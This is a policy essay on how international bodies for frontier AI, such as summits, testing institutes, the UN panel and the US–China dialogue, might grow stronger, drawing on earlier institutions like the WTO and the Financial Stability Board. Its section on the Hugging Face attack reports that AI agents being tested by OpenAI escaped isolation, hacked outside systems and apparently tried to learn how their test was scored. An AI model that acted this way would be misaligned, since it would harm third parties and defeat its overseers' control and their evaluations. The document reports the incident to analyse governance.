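The United States supported the WTO's court, the bribery convention and the IPCC, and later weakened or left each of them. No sudden international crisis came just before these reversals. A change of president can explain the pause in bribery cases in 2025, but not the dispute over WTO judges, because administrations of both parties followed the same policy.

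The damage a sponsor could do by withdrawing support depended on what the body needed from it. The WTO needed American consent to appoint each new appeals judge, so one government could stop appeals altogether. The bribery convention relied heavily on American prosecutors, but the other members kept their anti-bribery laws and the peer reviews continued. The IPCC lost its largest funder but could still write reports. In all three cases the written rules outlasted the sponsor's support, but judges, money and prosecutions were more vulnerable to its loss.

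A body can also weaken without losing a sponsor. The IPCC's dispute over its timetable began well before the American withdrawal, and Russia closed the OSCE's mission in Ukraine by refusing to extend it. Where decisions need consensus, a member can do similar damage by blocking them, even if it was never a sponsor.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers a larger set of cases, the withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. It finds that one member's departure may not affect how long an organisation lasts, but that several departures raise the risk of its death. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the remaining members may respond with reforms that strengthen the organisation. The WTO's interim appeal arrangement is a partial example, although the United States never left. However, the study measures survival, and the WTO can survive for decades without a working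 appeal court.

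## 2023–2026: International AI bodies so far

Governments began building international bodies for frontier AI in 2023. By December 2026 they had created a series of summits, a network of testing institutes, two scientific assessments, a code of conduct for companies, a UN conference and a dialogue between the United States and China. None of these is based on a treaty. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on what frontier models may do.

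### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on the risks but took on no specific obligations.

The most precise promises came from companies, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold, so it could keep its promise by setting the threshold high, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed it.

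France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 gave more attention to investment and public benefits than earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed its voluntary declaration.

The number of countries signing roughly tripled in a little over two years. The summits still have no secretariat, and nobody reviews whether governments keep their promises. Each host supplies the staff and largely sets the agenda, so the subject can change from one meeting to the next.

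### The testing institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. Their scientists test whether a model could, for example, help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers generally give the institutes access to models by agreement.

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which matter because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they ask the questions differently. The network has no central office. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the launch, but this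 was for research on AI-generated content. Britain, by comparison, had put an initial £100 million into the team that became its own institute.

The word "safety" then disappeared from the names of the main bodies. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Commerce Department told the centre to work on national security risks and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

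The new names narrowed the stated purpose to science and measurement. The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because both institutes continued to test for serious misuse and the network has never had regulatory powers, such as the power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each with about 100 contributing experts. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD named advisers for the first full report. Britain's institute provides the secretariat.

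The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report. Unlike with the IPCC, governments do not approve the summary line by line. This makes the report faster to produce and harder for a government to dilute, but it leaves every government free to dispute the findings later.

### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the process Japan had started that year. It lists eleven actions, such as testing models before and after release, reporting incidents and protecting models against theft. Most are worded too broadly for an outsider to prove a breach. For instance, developers are meant to take "appropriate measures" to reduce risks, but the code does not define "appropriate".

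The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a detailed questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare how developers say they test their models, and a company that gives a false answer risks embarrassment if someone exposes it.

The same organisation supports the much stricter bribery reviews, but the AI framework relies on what companies report about themselves. Nobody inspects their laboratories, grades their answers or penalises a company that does not report.

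### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and a conference of governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They are meant to review existing research but not recommend policies.

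Negotiators disagreed most about the panel's independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over who sat on it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Governments also limited UN staff to administrative and logistical support.

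The AI panel's founding resolution does not specify how the panel should adopt its working rules. Governments chose vague wording because they could not agree on anything more specific. The IPCC also began with few common rules and wrote them later, but it had a full session of member governments that could adopt them, and the AI panel has no equivalent body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to help. The panel will report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, though these undergo less scientific checking.

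The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026), who led the discussions on safety, report in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that 170 countries attended. They consider it a basic weakness that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, with no formal channel to carry the scientific panel's findings into the Dialogue's negotiations. They also want a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, like the one that supports the IPCC.

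None of the bodies described so far can bind a government in law, rule on a dispute or impose a penalty. They differ in the other features:

| Body | Participants | Precise rules | Staff and money | Review of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | Company promises with self-chosen thresholds | Supplied by each host | None |
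| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Some shared testing methods | Members' own staff, with Britain coordinating | None |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | None for governments or companies | A secretariat in Britain's institute | None |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | G7 governments and about 20 organisations | Eleven broad actions and a detailed questionnaire | OECD staff | Companies' own published answers |
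| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None for governments or companies | UN administrative support | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | 170 countries | None | UN support | None |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Four days after the Geneva meeting closed, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that developers use to share models and data. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated while it measured their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

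None of the international bodies had the authority to investigate the attack. It also raised a diplomatic problem, because a government that detects an intrusion may not be able to tell a runaway test from a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. By then OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

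### The call of 21 September

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at UN headquarters. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
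2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

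Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the statement falls far short of founding such an agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the statement is not binding, creates no testing system and does not define the levels of capability. Governments would have to negotiate all of this.

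The 22 original signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list. Most of the leading AI companies are based in countries that did not sign, where the signatories cannot inspect them.

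The attack on Hugging Face probably helped prompt the statement, which mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" without naming a company. But the statement came more than two months after the attack, and Støre said he was responding to concerns from people in AI companies. Several of those companies' leaders had called for slower development earlier in September.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of exploring an institution. He also welcomed the UN panel's first brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI, and urged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief showed that the panel could respond between its annual reports.

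### Canada's technology stability board

Canada signed the statement but was also promoting a smaller idea, a global body for "technology stability" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired that board from 2011 to 2018, endorsed the idea in mid-September. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised it with G7 counterparts on 22 September, after speaking to other G20 countries about AI safety the week before, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

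Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release. This would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators and does not inspect banks itself. Many countries have no AI regulator with comparable powers for a new board to coordinate. Canada would therefore need to give the board its own testers or rely on the national institutes. The second option would be closer to the Financial Stability Board's model.

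Carney pressed the issue again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). The board was still a proposal in early December.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in New York in September, led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The dialogue was part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a direct channel for AI incidents.

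The U.S. and Chinese announcements of the dialogue used slightly different terms. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government continued to write "AI", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More importantly, neither text made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. For example, a stolen model, an automated break-in or a market crash might or might not qualify.

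On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second rule is narrower. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human approval would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Bessent gives the broad rule first in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but then restates the agreement as one about any "major military operation".

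According to VOA, no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is therefore less precise than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

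China and the United States set 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December. The dialogue has senior leaders and a reason to meet again, but it has no staff of its own, no published rules and no way for one side to check what the other reports. It is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

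Technology controls are another source of strain. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing had proposed its own export controls on some Chinese AI tools, including those capable of hacking.

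In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a wider body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan emphasises sharing AI with developing countries. The 21 September statement also mentions this, but China did not sign it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign it either, but will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported on 1 December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said he would put AI at the top of the agenda. He warned that advanced systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human guidance, and said that no country could manage the risks alone.

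Burnham wants developers to disclose the risks they find, independent experts to test the most advanced models, and people to be able to detect a fault and intervene. He has asked the AI Security Institute to develop new international standards with industry and to offer its expertise to other countries. At home, he will chair a new ministerial committee on AI.

Carney welcomed the plan and said Canada was ready to work on it with Britain and other G20 members. The G20 includes both the United States and China, while the network of testing institutes includes the United States but not China. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its agenda changes each year with the presidency. Burnham has announced a priority for 2027, but any standards would still need other governments' support.

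### The American position

The United States is the hardest country to bring into a global arrangement, and its absence would matter most because most of the leading developers are based there. At the Indian summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright, though his government endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. In November, according to VOA, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

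Trump has been more open to rules that he negotiates with China. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. But he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The same week, Bessent argued that American companies must stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones.

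The Trump administration therefore accepts some cooperation on AI risks but opposes a global regulator, especially one that might slow American companies. It could still allow its testing centre to compare methods with other institutes or agree with Beijing on incident reports. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying a "grand bargain" or an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

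## Whether these paths could be repeated for frontier AI

The case for starting small is that governments that would refuse to let international inspectors into their AI companies will still send officials to a meeting. The United States opposes a global regulator, yet its testing centre belongs to an international network and its treasury secretary discusses AI risks with Beijing. A modest body could bring such governments together now and let their experts learn to test models the same way. It would then have people and draft rules ready when a crisis made governments willing to accept a stronger body.

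The history of the older bodies gives this argument some support. The G20 could create the Financial Stability Board soon after Lehman Brothers failed because the Forum already had members, a few staff and offices at the BIS. The OECD's bribery group compared national laws for years and then negotiated a treaty in about seven months. Starting small also suits current diplomatic practice. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that governments often prefer to extend existing institutions, and that American policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

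The plan could still fail. AI may advance too fast for it, or the crisis may do irreparable damage. The leading AI power may stay out, and the other members may have no way to make developers comply. The small body could also become an excuse for not building a stronger one.

### Thirty doublings or fewer than two

METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a system can complete. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*) both estimated that this task length doubles about every four months. METR's longer series, from 2019 to 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months. The table applies both rates to some of the intervals in the earlier cases.

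| Interval | Length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Forum to Board | 10 years | 30 doublings, about a billionfold | 17 doublings, about 140,000-fold |
| IPCC's founding to its written review rules | 5 years | 15 doublings, about 33,000-fold | 9 doublings, about 400-fold |
| Lehman's failure to the publication of Basel III | 27 months | 7 doublings, about 110-fold | 4 doublings, about 14-fold |
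| Lehman's failure to the Board | 6.5 months | 1.6 doublings, about threefold | 0.9 doublings, about twofold |

The billionfold figure is not a forecast. If a system can do one day's work today, thirty doublings would take it to a billion working days, or about four million years of one person's labour, and nobody could set it such a task. METR already considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The four-month rate also describes only a few years, when companies increased their spending on chips and data centres faster than they can sustain indefinitely. Progress could slow for lack of money, electricity or new ideas, or speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous.

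The comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even if progress slowed to one doubling a year, ten years would bring a thousandfold increase. A body that needed a decade to gain its first powers would probably be dealing with systems very different from those its founders had in mind.

The best argument that AI bodies could harden faster is that the Financial Stability Forum spent most of its ten years waiting, then quickly became the Financial Stability Board. The first AI bodies are already three years old, so some of the waiting is over. But relaunching the Forum as the Board was only the institutional part of the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The stricter bank rules took more than two years to write, and some large economies have still not applied all of them. To act within one or two doublings, an AI body would need its rules largely written before a crisis.

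Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that timing is also a problem because governments keep changing their minds about what kind of issue AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, distrusted their compromises and nearly let the law fail. Leicht expects the same to happen to any AI treaty that takes years to negotiate. An informal body is less exposed to this problem because it can rewrite its rules at the next meeting, as the Basel Committee did three times in the 1990s.

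### A crisis that nobody can repair

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could put new capital into the banks and write better rules for the next time. They might not have that chance after an AI crisis. If a model helped someone build a pathogen that spread around the world, a later agreement could not undo the deaths. If copies of a dangerous model were running on thousands of computers in many countries, governments might never find them all.

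Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, accept that such disasters are possible. They nevertheless think a crisis may be the only way to get binding global rules quickly, since the United States and China now put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Their advice is to prepare the agreements in advance. They base it on three earlier crises:

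| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Strong central banks, the G20 and the Forum | The Board and Basel III |
| WannaCry, 2017, malicious software that infected over 200,000 computers in a day | National cyber agencies, but no international body with jurisdiction | Clearer norms for states but few new arrangements |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization, which could not enforce its advice | Mostly separate national responses and a weak pandemic agreement |

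Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because the crisis hurt all the major economies, its causes were clear, capable institutions existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. During the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from, whom to blame, and who should get vaccines first.

Three crises are too few to establish which of these conditions mattered. The pandemic also weakens the case for relying on an existing body. The World Health Organization had a treaty, a large staff and decades of experience, far more than the Forum had in 2008, but these did not produce a common response. The two cases seem to differ in whether the most powerful governments saw themselves as victims of the same problem.

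The paper is more useful on how to prepare. Governments would first agree on the core of a draft treaty, including whom it covers, what they must do and how others can check that they do it. They would add separate modules for different emergencies and rely on existing agencies for enforcement. Suppose a model helped a criminal group design a virus. A biology module could already specify which tests developers must run, who receives the results and when a company must shut a model down, so leaders would only have to settle the dates and the list of models. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, shows that this can work, since an American-led draft existed years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

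Wilkinson and colleagues also want the national testing institutes to have formal duties in an emergency, and governments to agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger the plans. Such plans could limit the damage from an accident, but most would start only after it had happened. If the harm would be irreversible, a near-miss would have to be enough to make governments act.

Near-misses have sometimes been enough to prompt limited steps. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, but the discovery of its programme helped the nuclear suppliers agree on stricter export rules. The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was followed only by the Financial Stability Forum, which could not inspect anyone. No near-miss in the earlier cases led directly to inspections backed by penalties.

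The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern so far. Within five months, governments had issued several appeals, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but no government had accepted a new legal duty. The attack directly harmed only one company, so most leaders could regard it as someone else's problem. Leicht doubts that further alarms will have more effect, because officials get used to AI progress.

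### Rules without the leading power

None of the main steps in the earlier cases went ahead against firm American opposition. Leicht thinks the United States has even less reason to compromise on AI, because it can regulate most of the leading developers through its own laws and wants little from other countries in this area. He sees no good alternative sponsor, because Washington would distrust a Chinese plan and smaller powers have little to bargain with. American officials might also see smaller powers' proposals as an attempt to catch up.

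A coalition can still win commitments from American companies without their government. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call, an appeal for AI security. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to disclose known risks and plan how to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions. At a UN summit in Barbados the same month, Macron said the signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

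These promises are useful while they are easy to keep, but a company that fears losing its lead could drop them, and its own government would not object. The coalition's more lasting contribution may be technical work that the United States could join later, such as common tests and a standard form for reporting incidents. Its leaders seem to want to keep that possibility open. President Alexander Stubb of Finland told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but did not want people to reject the idea just because it was under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up because they are more focused. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency for a "Manchester charter" on keeping AI under human control, though the Emirati newspaper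 Al Bayan notes that this is still only a British proposal.

A bargain between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and require only two governments to agree. The best precedent is probably the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to keep from other countries without limiting their own arsenals. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals.

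Leicht points to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied, but the deal did not last. In both nuclear examples the great powers were restraining other countries. An AI agreement that slowed their own developers would be much harder to reach, and there was little sign of one at the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

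Other countries would also have no say in such a bargain, although an accident could harm them too. They might still follow it, as the rest of the Basel Committee largely did after the United States and Britain made a joint proposal in 1987. But those two governments were allies with similar banking systems, and each could check the other's figures.

### Chips, cloud computing and markets

Banks followed the Basel rules partly because they needed licences and loans abroad. AI developers also depend on outsiders, above all for chips. In November 2026, a new US rule required companies to get a licence to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Chinese companies might use them through local data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A similar licence could require the buyer to accept independent safety tests.

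The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. That makes sense for a rule meant to hold back China, but it also shows why it would be hard to use chips to enforce common safety rules. The US government controls much of the supply and would have to use that control against its own companies. Cloud computing has the same drawback. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the largest providers, are American, and Google would be enforcing rules on an industry in which it competes.

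Countries without chips or large data centres can still control access to their customers. In his message to the Barbados summit, Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. How well this worked would depend on how the cost of complying compared with the profit from those markets. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit in the countries that require independent tests. It will comply if testing delays its products and costs it $2 billion, but it will leave those countries if the rules force it to hold back its best model everywhere and cost it $15 billion.

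A condition on sales could also miss the most dangerous period, before a model goes on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. Governments could borrow from the 1991 American law on foreign banks and admit a model only if the developer's home country supervised its testing and its internal use of unreleased models. But this would require a capable AI regulator in the home country.

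The EU is the most obvious candidate to set such conditions because it has a large market and an AI law. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that others will follow it. Some countries that might have copied European rules have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the US and China. Within the EU, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the law's rules for the most general models.

There is also no obvious AI equivalent of the banks that made grey-listing costly. Regulators can fine a bank for dealing with a money launderer, but a company that buys a powerful model benefits from its abilities, while the risk of a catastrophe falls mostly on other people. The company may care whether the model leaks customer data, but it has less reason to ask whether the developer could lose control of the next model. Laws that made customers or insurers pay for such harm could change this.

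Leverage also requires a way to know who is complying. Inspectors might need to see a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as well as records of its training and the chips used for it. Companies guard this information from competitors, and governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on the technical side of verification, but he thinks suspicious governments would not trust the results. He compares the problem to disarmament, where inspections involve military secrets.

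An international body could begin with checks that require less access, such as confirming that a developer reported an incident on time or that an independent tester examined a model before its release. It could also review national testing institutes instead of companies, much as the Basel Committee grades countries' rules rather than their banks. Such checks would catch a company that skipped a required test, but not one that secretly trained a stronger model for its own use, which is the breach a rival government would worry about most.

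### Would a weak body get in the way?

An AI body could become a way for governments to deflect demands for strict rules, as the UN Forum on Forests may have been for some of its founders. A minister facing such demands could point to next year's summit and do nothing else.

Leicht argues more mildly that trying to build AI institutions in advance has mostly wasted effort. Britain's summits lost their focus on safety once more countries became involved, and he considers the G7 paralysed by disagreements over Russia and between the United States and Europe. He expects real agreements to come late, from leaders who meet in an emergency and deal with one narrow danger at a time. To prepare, he wants officials in more countries to understand AI, and short proposals that leaders could adopt in parts at short notice. He wrote before the events of 2026, which have mostly supported his view, since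 the new texts have remained voluntary.

However, Leicht's alternative needs some of what a small body provides. Somebody has to keep the proposals up to date as models change, and officials who have worked together will find it easier to meet in an emergency. Leicht warns that leaders may ignore experts in a crisis, as they did at Versailles in 1919. A standing group of testers that several governments already trusted would be harder to ignore. His argument counts more against ambitious treaties than against a small technical group.

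Little evidence so far suggests that the existing bodies have reduced the demand for stronger ones. The leaders who signed the September statement already had a UN panel, a Global Dialogue and a network of testing institutes, and they still asked for an institution that could verify compliance. But they asked governments only to "explore" it and to build on what exists, so governments could keep exploring indefinitely without creating it.

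Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, thinks governments can move much faster. In IPS Journal, she argues that they should first decide what an AI body must do and then give it the budget and experts to do it. She wants compulsory risk registers, an emergency procedure and an independent technical staff to assess countries. As in the OECD's bribery group, a country under review could not block the report about it.

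Her examples are better evidence that institutions can be set up quickly than that they become strong. Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force quickly in 1989, but it took eleven years to start listing non-members. The OECD's talks on corporate tax produced an agreed minimum rate of 15 per cent in 2021, but President Trump withdrew American support when he returned to office. Her best case is the International Energy Agency, which governments created by treaty in 1974, about a year after an oil embargo began. The embargo was already hurting the countries that joined, and they clearly benefited from agreeing to share oil in an emergency.

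Others want to found a powerful agency at once, often on the model of the IAEA. That would avoid decades of gradual growth and make it harder for governments to pretend that another conference was enough. But the IAEA also became stronger in steps. It opened in 1957, and most countries had to accept inspections of all their declared nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The failed investment treaty of 1998 shows the risk of demanding strong duties, tribunals and penalties in one negotiation. If the United States and China stayed out, a strong AI agency would have formal powers but could inspect few of the leading developers.

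Governments could combine the two approaches. A small body could run tests now while they drafted the treaty for a stronger one. To avoid the outcome of the forest talks, its founders could give it a specific job and a date by which members must vote on new powers. The 1997 deadlines helped keep the bribery negotiations moving, although they worked because the main exporting countries already wanted a deal.

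### How AI compares with each earlier path

| Path | Conditions AI meets | Conditions AI lacks | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT to the WTO | Large markets that developers want to enter | A binding agreement to build on, and benefits that outsiders would lose | Whether any leading power would accept outside rulings |
| Export-control clubs | Few suppliers of advanced chips and models, and existing licensing laws for chips | An agreed list of dangerous capabilities, and a club that includes both the United States and China | Whether the two share an interest in keeping such capabilities from others |
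| Basel Committee | Developers who fear that caution will help their rivals | Supervisors with similar powers, and a simple measure like the 8 per cent rule | Whether investors and customers would avoid unsafe developers |
| IPCC | Two scientific assessments and many willing experts | Open access to the main evidence, much of which companies hold | Whether the findings will lead to a treaty |
| OECD bribery group | The OECD's staff and experience with reviews | A strict American law and an American government that wants others to copy it | Whether developers will lobby for common rules |
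| Financial Action Task Force | National institutes that could help assess others | Ratings, and private firms with a reason to act on them | Whether governments would publish a poor rating of an ally |
| Financial Stability Board | Several loose bodies that a crisis could strengthen | National regulators to coordinate | Whether a crisis would hit the leading powers alike and leave time to respond |

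Ramos notes that the Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job at home, so they can turn an agreement in Basel into an order to a bank. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she finds none that can investigate or punish companies. Even if an international AI body agreed on an excellent test, most of its members would have nobody to enforce it.

The IPCC's path would also be harder to repeat for AI. *International AI Institutions* cites the objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments, and that experts disagree more about some AI risks than climate scientists did about warming. Researchers also need a developer's help to study a model it has not released, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

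The AI industry's position is less clear than that of the American exporters who wanted a ban on foreign bribery. Some AI executives now want everyone to slow down, and they could hardly do so alone without falling behind competitors. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, so the US government is not getting a single shared request from its companies.

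Frontier AI is easier to regulate than forests in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and they can afford to have them tested. A forest treaty would have had to reach millions of farmers and loggers, many of them poor. Regulating AI could become harder if cheaper methods let many more groups build models with the same dangerous abilities.
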